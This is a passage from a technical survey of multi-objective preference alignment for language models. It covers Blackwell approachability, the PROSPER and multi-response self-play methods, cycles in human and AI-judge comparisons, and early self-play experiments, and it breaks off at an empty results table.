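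After each round, Blackwell's algorithm compares the running average payoff with the nearest point of the target, weights each objective by how far it falls short, and plays a policy that does well in the resulting weighted game. Such a policy exists because fixed weights combine the payoffs into a single number, so the minimax theorem applies. *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning* (2026) uses the same step for an algorithm that resets its weights every round.

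In the example, the learner can meet the target on average while losing completely on one objective in each round. In the first round, the learner answers A and the opponent answers B, so the learner scores 100% on objective 1 and 0% on objective 2. Objective 2 is now behind, so the learner answers B in the second round. If the opponent switches to A, the scores are 0% and 100%. The average over the two rounds is 50% on both objectives, which meets the target.

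A developer cannot turn this average into a guarantee for one deployed model. The model from the first round always answers A, and a rival that always answers B beats it every time on objective 2. Mixing the models from the two rounds gives the even mixture, which guarantees only 25%. The learner averaged 50% because it could react to the running scores, which a released model with fixed parameters cannot do.

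In the one-objective proof, the guarantee carried over to the average policy because low regret limits how much any fixed rival could have gained over all the rounds. Approachability only limits the shortfall against the moves the opponent actually made. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) presents it as a relaxed goal for cases where the learner cannot reach the target in one step. Bhatia and colleagues note that choosing a policy from preferences is usually a one-shot problem, so they minimise a distance instead. When the opponent is the learner's own copy, the payoffs are 1/2 on every objective from the first round, so even Blackwell's algorithm has nothing to correct.

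### When one learner is still enough

Fixed weights are the simplest case, because they reduce the game to one objective. The weights may differ between prompts but must not change in response to the learner's results. The policy self-play finds may still do very badly on one objective, as "always A" does.

Other ways of combining the objectives also work if the overall verdict is antisymmetric, which Cai and colleagues give as the condition for the players' payoffs to have a constant sum. A majority vote over an odd number of objectives meets this condition, and so does an AI judge that reads a whole checklist and names one winner, if developers average out any order bias. Using the score on the worst objective does not meet it, because A and B each score zero against the other, for a total of zero, while two identical responses score 1/2 each, for a total of one.

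The objectives have to be combined for each pair of responses, before averaging over the responses the policies might produce. This keeps the win rate linear in each policy, which the self-play proof also requires. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, linearity fails because 60% of people prefer one driving policy to another, but a majority prefers an equal mixture of the two to either one. A passenger can experience both driving styles during one ride, whereas a judge comparing two answers sees only one response from each model. Linearity is therefore a safer assumption for single answers than for long interactions.

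Self-play can also succeed if one policy wins at least half its comparisons on every objective. That policy is then a von Neumann winner under any fixed weights, and the conflict between the orders of play disappears. But the existence of such a policy doesn't guarantee that self-play will find it. If the example gains a response C that ties with A and B on both objectives, "always C" guarantees 1/2 everywhere. With equal weights, however, all three responses tie on average, so self-play can still remain at "always B". If C instead beats both A and B 60% of the time on each objective, it is the only winner of the weighted game, and a no-regret learner will find it. Self-play is therefore reliable when the weighted game has a single winner and that winner meets every floor.

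### Whether the gap calls for a trained adversary

Zhang and colleagues infer from the failure of the minimax theorem that self-play methods do not extend directly to several objectives. The two-response example supports this, since plain self-play can stay forever at a policy that guarantees nothing.

This doesn't show that adversarial training is necessary, and Zhang and colleagues say only that it seems so. To improve the learner's guarantee, training needs some source of damaging pairs of objectives and responses, and a second trained model is one possible source. In the example, checking four pairs is enough, and for any short list of responses the convex programme of Bhatia and colleagues solves the problem without training an opponent. Zhang and colleagues say this earlier definition of a winner "implicitly requires" adversarial training, but that is only plausible when there are too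 many responses to list. Their practical objection is that computing a best response over all adversary policies is infeasible for current language models. That makes the search hard, but it doesn't establish that training an adversary is the only way to search, or even a good one. Developers could also draw rival responses from existing models or, as Zhang and colleagues do, keep the opponent close enough to the reference policy that a formula describes it.

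A fixed pool of rivals can only reveal weaknesses that some response in the pool exploits. The best theoretical argument for a trained adversary is that it could find responses that neither the learner nor the reference policy is likely to produce. But a second copy of the model, trained only to lower the learner's worst score, would be the wrong design. In the example, such an adversary has a single q for all objectives. The learner's updates move p towards q and the adversary's updates move q away from p, with no equilibrium to reach because the game's value depends on which player moves first. An adversary that is told which objective will be used to score its answer, and can answer differently for each, has an equilibrium with the learner.

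## Theory of two ways to avoid training an opponent

An adversary that knows which objective will judge its answer can expose a learner's failures, but it doesn't have to be a trained model. Zhang and colleagues compute one with a formula from responses that the reference policy already gives. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) instead changes the task so that the model offers several responses and the user picks one. This also requires training only one learner.

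### From three players to one

The method of Zhang and colleagues is called PROSPER, for "Preference-based Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics" (a rubric is a checklist). Like the Blackwell winner for a floor on every objective, it aims for the best guaranteed score on the worst objective, but it charges the opponent for departing from the reference policy. Against the weight adversary w and the opponent π′, the learner's score is

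V(π) = min over w of min over π′ of E_x[ Σ_k w_k(x) P^k(π ≻ π′ | x) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ]

Zhang and colleagues call a policy that maximises V a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and when the reference is uniform, a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus.

The learner is not penalized. Games with one objective usually penalize both players, as does the one in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which extends Nash learning to diffusion models, a type of model best known for generating images. Penalizing both players keeps the game symmetric, whereas PROSPER's game is asymmetric even when there is only one objective. PROSPER doesn't need symmetry, because the learner always commits first and the other two players' best replies can be computed exactly.

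The opponent's reply comes first. Fix the learner and the weights, and let s(y′) be the learner's weighted win rate against response y′. The worst opponent is then

π′(y′ | x) ∝ π_ref(y′ | x) × exp(−s(y′)/β)

This is the reference policy with extra weight on the responses that the learner handles badly. At β = 0.1, if the learner's score against one response is 0.1 lower than against another, the first response gains a factor of about 2.7 relative to the second. The formula is exact because the opponent's total cost for any π′ equals β times the KL divergence between π′ and this reweighted policy, plus a constant. The cost is lowest when the two are identical, and the constant that remains is

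−β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(−s(y′)/β) over responses y′ from the reference policy

This quantity is a soft minimum. When β is very large, it is the learner's average score against the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the learner's score against the most damaging response the reference policy can give.

The worst-case weights are easier to find because they put all the weight on one objective. Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that −β log Z is concave in w, since a concave function over the set of possible weights has its minimum at a corner. For a checklist of six items, the algorithm therefore computes −β log Z once per item and keeps the lowest value. Each item has its own reweighted opponent, so the adversary can respond differently to each objective, which is necessary for an equilibrium to exist.

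Only the learner is left to train. For a fixed objective and opponent, its score is linear in π. V is the lowest of many such scores, so it is concave in π. As with the convex programme of Bhatia and colleagues, this means an algorithm cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy, but only if it adjusts response probabilities directly.

### The regression update

To improve V, the learner needs a reward for each response z. The gradient of V supplies one, and it has a simple meaning: g(z) is the win rate of z against the reweighted opponent, on the objective where the learner currently does worst. The ideal update is

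π_{t+1}(z | x) ∝ π_t(z | x) × exp(η g(z))

This is the Hedge update from the one-objective theory, except that the reweighted opponent replaces the copy of the learner and the judge is restricted to one objective.

Nobody can apply this update to every possible response of a language model, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over all of them. PROSPER avoids the sum by comparing two responses to the same prompt, z from the current policy and z′ from the reference. The rescaling factor is the same for both, so it cancels when one log-probability change is subtracted from the other. The network is then trained to minimise the average of

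( (1/η) [ ln(π_θ(z)/π_t(z)) − ln(π_θ(z′)/π_t(z′)) ] − [ g(z) − g(z′) ] )²

where π_θ is the network being fitted. If z earns 0.5 more than z′ and η = 1, the network should raise the log-probability of z by 0.5 more than that of z′. The whole update is an ordinary least-squares problem.

In practice, the algorithm estimates g by sampling M responses from the current policy and M from the reference policy, which the judge compares on every objective. It reweights only the M reference responses, so however small β is, the estimated opponent can at most put all its weight on the most damaging of them. Zhang and colleagues use M = 2 in their experiments, which makes their opponent much weaker than the one in the formula.

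### The two responses again

In the earlier example, objective 1 always prefers A, objective 2 always prefers B, and identical responses tie. Let the learner answer A with probability p, and let the reference policy answer A and B equally often. On objective 1, the learner scores p/2 against A and (1 + p)/2 against B. Substituting these into −β log Z, and doing the same for objective 2, gives

V(π) = min(p, 1 − p)/2 + β log( 2 / (1 + e^(−1/(2β))) )

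The first term is the guarantee against an unrestricted opponent. The second depends only on β and rises from 0 towards 1/4 as the penalty gets stronger.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | Opponent fixed at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V of the even mixture | 0.319 | 0.469 | 0.500 |
| V of "always A" | 0.069 | 0.219 | 0.250 |
| Opponent's probability of the more damaging response | 99.3% | 62.2% | 50.0% |

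The even mixture has the highest V at every β, and it beats "always A" by 0.25 each time. Self-play gives every policy the same score here, so only V distinguishes them. If the learner starts with A at 20%, it does worst on objective 1, where A earns 0.5 more than B. One exact update with η = 1 raises A to about 29%. Once A's share passes one half, objective 2 becomes the worse one and the updates reduce A's share.

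The even mixture is the same policy in every column, and its score rises only because the opponent gets weaker. An unrestricted opponent still holds its score to 0.25, so the higher scores at β = 1 do not mean a more robust policy.

When the reference strongly favors one answer, the penalty also changes which policy maximizes V. Suppose the reference answers A 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, V is highest when the learner answers A about 71% of the time, and a rival that always answers B then holds it to 14% on objective 2. At β = 1, the learner answers A about 90% of the time, and that figure drops to 5%. A strong penalty makes the opponent nearly identical to the reference, so the learner does best by nearly copying the reference too. The learner is not penalized for leaving the reference, but the reference still affects the result because it determines which opponents the learner faces.

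### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues bounds how far PROSPER falls short of the best achievable V. After T rounds, at least one policy π̂ among those produced satisfies, with the constants from their proof,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2A √(ln N / T) + √(10 C ε)

Here π* is a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner, N is the number of possible responses, and A bounds the difference between the reward used for any response and the policy's average reward.

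The first term accounts for stopping after T rounds. In the two-response example, A is at most 1/2 with exact updates, so this term falls to 0.1 after about 70 rounds. Zhang and colleagues train for two rounds of sampling, judging and fitting, far too few for the bound to be informative about a language model.

The second term is the cost of imperfect fitting. The theorem assumes that the least-squares error in each round is at most ε, measured on pairs of responses from the current and reference policies. The best policy may give other responses, on which nobody has measured the error. The coverage coefficient accounts for this:

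C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses

If the best policy gives some response 50% of the time and the reference gives it 5% of the time, C is at least 10. If the reference is uniform and the best policy is the even mixture, C is 1. If the best policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in a million samples, C is a million, and keeping the second term below 0.1 requires ε below one in a billion.

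The proof starts from a uniform policy, but the algorithm starts from the reference. This mismatch is easy to fix because the proof uses ln N only to bound the KL divergence between π* and the starting policy. If the starting policy is the reference, that divergence is at most ln C, so ln C can replace ln N once the step size is adjusted. The new bound no longer grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model, but both of its terms now depend on coverage.

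One advantage of PROSPER's guarantee over the basic self-play theorem is that it applies to a single saved policy instead of an average of all of them. The learner faces a newly computed worst opponent in every round, and its average shortfall in V is small, so at least one saved policy must have a shortfall no larger than the average. The theorem doesn't identify that policy, but developers can estimate V for each one and keep the best.

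### How far from the reference the guarantee reaches

V is a score that includes a penalty, and developers usually want to know a win rate. The definition of V leads directly to a bound on win rates, although Zhang and colleagues do not state it. V is the lowest value of the penalised score over all objectives and opponents, so it can't exceed the value for any particular objective k and opponent π′. Rearranging gives

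P^k(π ≻ π′) ≥ V(π) − β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

with each quantity averaged over prompts.

A rival that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.693, from the uniform reference. For the even mixture at β = 0.1, the bound is therefore 0.319 − 0.069 ≈ 0.249 (computed before rounding the terms), close to the true worst score of 0.25. At β = 1 the policy still scores 0.25, but the bound is 0.469 − 0.693, which is negative, so the policy's V can no longer be used to prove that score.

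The bound guarantees nothing against any rival whose divergence from the reference policy is V(π)/β or more. A rival that always gives the same response has a divergence of log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's probability of giving that response. With V = 0.319 and β = 0.1, the bound is therefore useful against such a rival only if the reference policy gives its response more than about 4% of the time.

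For language models, this guarantee extends only to rivals close to the reference, because divergence adds up over the tokens, or word fragments, of a response. A rival that differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 per token has a divergence of 5 after 500 tokens. At β = 0.1, a learner needs V above 0.5 for the bound to guarantee anything against that rival. The hyperparameter tables in *Back to Blackwell* don't give β, so readers can't calculate how far the guarantee extends for the trained models.

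A policy can also have a good V and lose every comparison to a distant rival. If a new response C always beats A and B on both objectives, but the reference produces it only once in a million samples, the V of the even mixture at β = 0.1 stays at 0.319 to three decimals. The policy "always C" has a V of almost 1, so V does identify it as better. But the learner has to sample C before any reward can reinforce it, and the current and reference policies almost never produce it. The rarity of C therefore makes the mixture's V uninformative about this rival and the theorem's coverage coefficient enormous.

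This suggests that the need for a trained opponent depends first on how far the rivals that matter are from the reference. If they are close, the formula already gives the worst of them, and training another model to find it adds computation but no information. The guarantee does not cover rivals further away than V(π)/β. Lowering β extends the guarantee to more distant rivals in theory, but finding a response that the reference gives with probability q takes about 1/q samples. A trained opponent could move towards such responses gradually. Developers could also sample rivals from other models or move the reference policy during training, as Wang and colleagues do with one objective, but the theorem assumes a fixed reference.

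PROSPER's penalty keeps the rivals near the reference, but the learner's own responses can still drift away from the region where a learned preference function is most accurate. The step size η limits the drift in each update, but nothing in V pulls the learner back if it finds responses that the judge overrates.

### Several responses instead of one

Cai and Zheng take users as the source of the conflict. Some prefer A and others prefer B, so no single response suits both groups. Suppose the model gives k responses to each prompt and the user keeps their favourite. The model succeeds against a rival's single response if the user likes at least one of the k responses as much as the rival's. They prove that, for every k, some policy succeeds at least

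k/(k + 1)

of the time against every rival when it draws k responses independently. This is 1/2 for one response, 2/3 for two and 90% for nine.

No method can do better in general. For example, users might rank a very large set of possible responses completely at random. Whatever k responses the model offers, a rival's different response is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the k + 1, so it comes first with probability 1/(k + 1). With k = 1, the model can't win much more than half the time, however well developers train it.

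Drawing several responses from a von Neumann winner doesn't achieve this rate. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the von Neumann winner always answers A, so a hundred draws are all A. A rival that always answers B still wins 49% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that such cases exist for every k, with a success rate arbitrarily close to one half.

The policy they use instead comes from a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if a random user strictly prefers it to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which every player uses the same policy. At most one player can win, and all are equally likely to, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can gain by switching policies, so no other policy can beat k draws from the shared policy with probability greater than 1/(k + 1).

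With the 51/49 split and k = 2, the equilibrium policy answers A about 50.5% of the time. A rival that always answers B wins only when both draws are A and the user prefers B, which happens in about 12.5% of cases. The model therefore succeeds about 87.5% of the time, well above the worst-case rate of 2/3.

An earlier multiplayer method, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, sets each player's reward to its average win rate against the others. Cai and Zheng point out that a von Neumann winner is already an equilibrium of that game, so players have no incentive to diversify. In Cai and Zheng's game, a player must beat all the others at once, which rewards responses that the others are unlikely to give.

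### One learner for an asymmetric game

Self-play in the game with k + 1 players requires only one model, because all players follow the same updates. But for k above 1, there is no general proof that no-regret self-play reaches the equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove a weaker result about saved versions of the model. If developers pick one of the T versions at random for each prompt and draw all k responses from it, the success rate is at least k/(k + 1) − Reg(T)/T. This avoids training an opponent but requires storing every version.

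A different formulation removes the storage. Two players each have one policy, and the learner draws k responses while the opponent draws ℓ. If k and ℓ differ, the players can't swap roles, so the symmetry argument for one objective does not apply. But if both players use the same policy, all k + ℓ responses come from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the best, provided ties are broken at random. The learner's win rate is therefore k/(k + ℓ) whatever the shared policy is.

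If both policies change by the same small amount, the win rate stays at k/(k + ℓ), so the effect of the learner's change must exactly cancel the effect of the opponent's. The change that helps the learner most therefore also helps the opponent most. As with one objective, two learners that start out identical and use the same gradient-based algorithm stay identical, so developers need to train only one.

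The surviving learner finds a solution if the payoff is concave in the learner's policy and convex in the opponent's. Cai and Zheng prove both properties when each user chooses the response they value most, though their values may include random noise and the population as a whole may have cyclic preferences. Under these conditions, the last policy of Liu and colleagues' COMAL algorithm converges to a solution, so with ℓ = 1 a single model achieves k/(k + 1) in the limit. The initial policy must be able to give exactly the same responses as the solution, and the result does not establish how many updates are needed.

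The worst-objective score in the two-response example meets all of these conditions except convexity in the opponent's policy. One learner can therefore solve an asymmetric game, but not a game in which mixing makes the opponent's best attacks ineffective.

### Different users and different requirements

A success rate of k/(k + 1) is an average over users, so a small group may still prefer the rival's response every time. With k = 2, for example, the guarantee allows a third of users to prefer the rival's response. However, if a group makes up a share s of users, its members can prefer the rival's response at most 1/((k + 1)s) of the time, because otherwise that group alone would exceed the 1/(k + 1) allowed across all users. For m groups of equal size, 2m − 1 responses therefore guarantee each group a success rate of at least one half.

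For six groups, this means eleven responses. In the earlier extreme case, where a different response was best for each of six objectives, a single response guaranteed only 1/12 on the worst objective. If the objectives are six groups of users, eleven draws from an even mixture of the six responses include any given group's favourite about 87% of the time.

The improvement depends on each group being able to take a different response. A user with a six-item checklist needs one response that satisfies all six. If the user gets eleven responses that each satisfy a different item or two, they have to decide which items to give up. The theory of Cai and Zheng assumes that each user has already settled such trade-offs in a personal ranking or a personal value for each response. It also leaves out objectives that protect someone other than the user. If a model offers a harmful response next to a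 harmless one, a user who wants the harmful one can still take it, so adding the harmless one doesn't protect anyone.

Someone must also choose among the responses. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could predict the user's favourite, in which case the guarantee depends on how accurate those predictions are. They report no experiments with language models, but they prove that a policy designed for k responses keeps a success rate of at least ℓ/(k + 1) when it gives only ℓ of them. A user who sees just one response from a policy designed for nine is therefore guaranteed a success rate of only 10%, compared with 50% from a policy designed to give a single response.

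## Measurements of how people and AI judges compare answers

In theory, self-play fails when objectives favour different responses and each objective must reach a minimum level. Cyclic preferences cause other problems, mainly for reward models. Measurements show that conflicting objectives and cyclic preferences both occur in real comparisons, but most studies of AI judges count only cycles.

### People comparing self-driving cars

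In the earlier driving example from Bhatia and colleagues, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one. If win rates were linear, an even mixture of the two would win only 45% of comparisons with the comfortable policy. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that most people prefer the mixture because it does acceptably on both comfort and speed.

Their user study used five simulated driving policies. A keeps to the right-hand lane and drives slowly, B drives as fast as possible, C is cautious, D is drawn towards other cars and obstacles, and E overtakes when it can. Fifty people recruited online watched clips of the policies on three roads. For every pair, they chose which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would rather ride in.

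C won the overall comparison, beating each rival with 57% to 75% of the votes. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and it is also the only von Neumann winner. C also won under all nine sets of criterion weights that Bhatia and colleagues tried, so self-play on any of these combined verdicts would lead to C.

When the criteria are judged separately, however, B beats C 89% of the time on quickness, although C beats B 68% to 70% of the time on the other four. C can therefore guarantee a win rate of only 11% on its worst criterion. If a mixture's win rate on each criterion is the weighted average of its components' win rates, the published tables imply that a mixture of 31% B and 69% E guarantees more than 37% on all five criteria, and that no mixture can guarantee more than about 39%. On these real preferences, self-play on the overall verdict finds C, whose guarantee is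 far below the best available.

Bhatia and colleagues did not use equal floors. Before collecting data, they fixed two target sets and later computed a mixture for each:

| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Required win rates | 20% on quickness, 40% on collision risk, 30% on the rest | 25% on each criterion, and 90% in total for aggressiveness and collision risk |
| Main ingredients | 31% E, 30% C | 65% E, 31% C |
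| Share preferring it to C | 29% | 66% |
| Share preferring it to E | 39% | 51% |

Forty-one people compared these mixtures with the original policies, and 27 preferred R2 to C (one-sided p = 0.0298). The hypothesis was that at least one of the two mixtures would beat C, and doubling the p-value to account for the two comparisons raises it to about 0.06. A 95% confidence interval for the share preferring R2 is roughly 50% to 80%. R2 also at best tied with E, which is not a mixture.

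R1 lost to C, which 71% of people preferred, and this shows how much depends on the target set. According to the first group's answers, E by itself meets every requirement in R1's target set. E and R1 are therefore both Blackwell winners for that target, and the definition favors neither, although 61% of people preferred E. R2's target is more selective. Among mixtures of only C and E, only those with about 29% to 33% C meet it.

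R2's success is also hard to attribute to the theory, which assumes that win rates are linear on each criterion. Given that assumption and the first group's answers, R2 should have won between 42% and 46% of comparisons with C on every criterion. It won 44% on quickness but between 59% and 71% on the other four. One possible reason is that the car drew a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, so an 80-step clip could combine several driving styles and resemble none of them. The second group may also have had different tastes from the first.

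The tables contain cycles too. On conservativeness, D beats C with 52%, C beats A with 55%, and A beats D with 57%, so this criterion has no Condorcet winner. On collision risk, A beats B, B beats E, and E beats A, but C beats all of them and is still the Condorcet winner. The narrowest win in each cycle is weak evidence. The percentages fit 44 sets of answers rather than 50, so a 52% win is 23 people against 21, and one changed vote would make it a tie.

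### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Zhang and colleagues looked for cycles and missing Condorcet winners on 100 prompts held out from training. For each prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated several responses, and the larger Qwen3-14B compared them in pairs. One version of the judge gave each pair a single score based on the whole checklist, while the other scored each checklist item separately. To reduce noise and order bias, they averaged repeated verdicts from both orders of presentation.

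Both versions frequently produced cycles when there were enough responses to compare. Judging items separately made cycles and missing Condorcet winners less common but eliminated neither. The reduction fits the idea that some cycles come from combining several criteria into one verdict. But the rates for separate items are averages over items, so a prompt with a long checklist is more likely to have at least one cycle. If each of six items had an independent 10% chance of a cycle, 47% of prompts would have at least one.

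The number of responses also matters, because more responses can form more cycles. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three responses and 62.5% of sets of four. Two other studies report cycle rates that can be compared with these baselines. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from three chatbots at a time. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, tested newer judges on sets of four responses.

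| Judge | Responses per set | Sets with intransitive verdicts | Coin-flip judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 3.98–8.45% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 20.87–22.86% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, four judging prompts | 4 | 2.3–6.7% | 62.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its preferences changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo had its highest rate when the three chatbots were about equally good, and its lowest when they clearly differed in quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) cites older work on voting that found that cycles are ubiquitous among nearly equal options. The literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) likewise concludes that cycles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them.

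Cycles on individual prompts can disappear in averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) also found none among four models, one of which was clearly the best. Neither result rules out cycles in training, because a policy can choose its answer to each prompt separately and is rewarded for each one.

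Studies also differ in what they count as a violation of transitivity. In the driving data, C beats E on predictability and E beats A, but C and A tie. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines this pattern as a violation, whereas Liu and colleagues ignore ties when they look for cycles. This difference may help explain why Xu and colleagues found more intransitivity when they allowed ties, yet the judging prompt with the fewest cycles in *Voting with the Graph* was a cautious one that often produced ties.

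### Telling noise from real cycles

A judge with a perfectly consistent ranking can still produce cycles if its verdicts are noisy. Suppose it ranks A above B and B above C, but each verdict has an independent probability e of coming out the wrong way round. There are two ways to get a cycle:

- Only the verdict on A and C flips, with probability e(1 − e)².
- The other two verdicts flip and the one on A and C does not, with probability e²(1 − e).

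These add up to e(1 − e). Random errors in 4% to 9% of verdicts could therefore produce all the intransitivity in GPT-4-Turbo's results, so we can't tell from the rate alone whether any of the cycles are real.

Liu and colleagues interpret cycles mainly as random error, but they use a noise model in which a true ranking exists, so every cycle is an error by definition. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that random error is not the full explanation. Some cycles remained even when swapping the order of the answers changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's three preferences. They suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced its order bias but made intransitive verdicts more common.

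A judge with a low cycle rate can still be inaccurate. With one judging prompt, Qwen3-32B was right in 85.7% of comparisons and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, about 34% of sets would contain a cycle. Many of its mistakes must therefore form a consistent but wrong ranking, and self-play on such a ranking will train the model towards the wrong answers.

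### Which of these defeats self-play

Self-play works even when preferences within one objective are cyclic, because the one-objective theorem covers that case. It can also work with cyclic preferences across several objectives. For example, if two checklist items have exactly the same cyclic preferences, they share a von Neumann winner, and self-play on their average finds a policy that works for both.

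Random noise doesn't defeat self-play in principle. If a judge flips a coin in a share ε of its verdicts, a true win rate P becomes

(1 − ε)P + ε/2

If a judge decides a fixed share of all comparisons at random, every margin shrinks by the same factor. The von Neumann winner stays the same, but training needs more comparisons to find it. Noise is more harmful when it differs between objectives and training focuses on the one with the lowest measured win rate. For example, if half the verdicts on one objective are random, a true win rate of 10% looks like 30%. Training would then focus on a reliably judged objective at 25%, even though the learner is doing worse on the noisy one.

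When each objective has a floor, self-play fails because the objectives conflict, which can happen without cycles or noise. In the driving study, people consistently ranked B first for quickness and C first for low aggressiveness, and no policy could fully satisfy both criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how such conflicts turn into cycles when models are compared by majority vote across several measures. It used test results from 57 academic subjects and measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length. In 51 subjects, at least one of the 20 possible groups of three measures produced a majority cycle. This total is generous because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count.

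The cycle rates that Zhang and colleagues report do not measure how often checklist items favour different responses. A judge could have no cycles on any item and still create the two-response conflict in which self-play fails. It would be more useful to compare the worst-item guarantee of the policy that self-play finds with that of the best mixture of the sampled responses. In the driving data, the guarantee is 11% for the self-play policy and at least 37% for the best mixture. The same kind of pairwise comparisons that reveal cycles would be enough to compute both guarantees for an AI judge.

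### From measured preferences to training

All of these studies measure preferences over a fixed set of options, but training changes the responses being compared. A Condorcet winner among eight sampled responses could easily lose to a ninth. If a model's responses become more alike as it trains, cycles may also become more common, since Xu and colleagues found more of them among chatbots of similar quality. Training may also produce responses outside the original sample that the judge overrates.

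Liu and colleagues provide a rare direct test of whether the cycle rate affects training. They trained Qwen3-14B by rewarding each response according to how often it beat the model's other responses, much like the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, and repeated this with four judging prompts. Training with the prompt that produced cycles in 2.3% of sets led to a score of 51.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 50.6 for the prompt that produced them in 6.7%. The standard deviations across runs were 0.9 and 1.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The low-cycle prompt was also less accurate (76.8% against 85.7%), so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cycles.

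A table of preferences also cannot show whether training needs an adversary. Checking all 25 combinations of rival and criterion reveals the worst case for any mixture of the five driving policies, but any sample of responses may miss the ones that would most damage a language model. Only training experiments can show whether a trained opponent would find those responses and whether the learner would improve as a result.

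## Self-play experiments with one objective

The strongest experimental evidence for self-play comes from small problems where researchers can calculate the von Neumann winner. Language models also score higher on benchmarks after self-play, but those experiments rarely separate the effect of self-play from that of collecting new responses in every round.

### Control tasks

Swamy and colleagues first tested their method, SPO, on a choice between three options. They combined the preferences of three groups that ranked the options differently, varying each group's share, so that the combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO learned almost exactly the von Neumann winner across the range of mixtures. A policy that maximised a Bradley–Terry reward typically ended up choosing a single option.

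Fresh data cannot explain this result, because both methods could request new verdicts throughout training. They also used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and network size, and differed only in the reward. SPO used the share of comparisons won against recent behaviour, while the alternative used the score from a continually refitted reward model. Fresh data did help the reward model, whose performance fell consistently when Swamy and colleagues stopped updating it partway through training.

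The next test used a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge compared where two runs ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the run further from the centre won. Every direction therefore loses to another, and by symmetry the winner spreads its runs evenly around the circle. During training the robot's end point moved round in full circles, so on average it matched the winner. A single saved version that favours one direction would still lose to a robot that stops slightly further round.

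Swamy and colleagues also used standard robot-control tasks that have a true reward. When the verdicts followed that reward, SPO generally learned at least as quickly as training with a reward model. When they flipped a random share of the verdicts, SPO did about as well as the reward-model approach on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors by pooling many verdicts into one score, and SPO has no such step. This is a disadvantage if the judge makes as many errors as many AI judges do.

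The goal of the last task was to earn as much reward as possible, with a cap on the reward earned in the final quarter of each run. A robot that obeyed the cap and earned reward at a steady rate could earn at most four times the cap. Robots trained with SPO consistently exceeded that total, while those trained with the reward model often didn't. However, this reward model scored each moment using only the robot's current state and action, so it could not represent a rule about one part of a run. Reward models for language score the whole response, so SPO's advantage here may not extend to language models.

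### Separating self-play from fresh data

Most self-play methods for language models work in rounds of sampling, judging and training. The usual baseline, iterative DPO, follows the same steps with DPO's loss. Both responses in each pair come from the current model, so the model already competes with itself. Comparing a self-play method with iterative DPO therefore tests the loss function more than the choice of opponent.

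A sharper control would collect fresh responses in every round but compare them with responses from a frozen model. Even this control would reveal a difference only if the judge's verdicts don't fit a single score, as when they form a cycle, because only then can the opponent change how the responses rank. If the verdicts fit a Bradley–Terry score, a higher-scoring response has a higher win rate against every opponent, so the ranking of five responses is the same whichever opponent they face. Most of the comparisons below use weaker controls.

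### Three rounds with a small judge

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, applied self-play to language models with a method called SPPO, which they developed independently of SPO. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, using a third of them in each of three rounds. The model gave five responses per prompt. PairRM, a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and training used the best and the worst. For each response y, SPPO adjusts the network to bring these two quantities together:

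ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) ≈ η (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)

Here P̂ is y's average win rate against the five responses. This is Hedge's update with a constant in place of the exact rescaling factor.

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so a response that wins 60% of its comparisons should become e^100 times as probable, though training presumably stops well short of that. Their convergence theorem assumes exact updates and a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, so the experiments do not really test it.

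The main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo judges the model's responses against its own, and a statistical correction offsets its bias towards long answers. The base model's corrected win rate was 17.1%. Wu and colleagues also trained it with iterative DPO and with iterative IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one. All three methods used the same prompts, judge and selection of pairs. The table also gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, on which the base model scored 41.9%.

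| Method | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per response, round 3 | GSM8K, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
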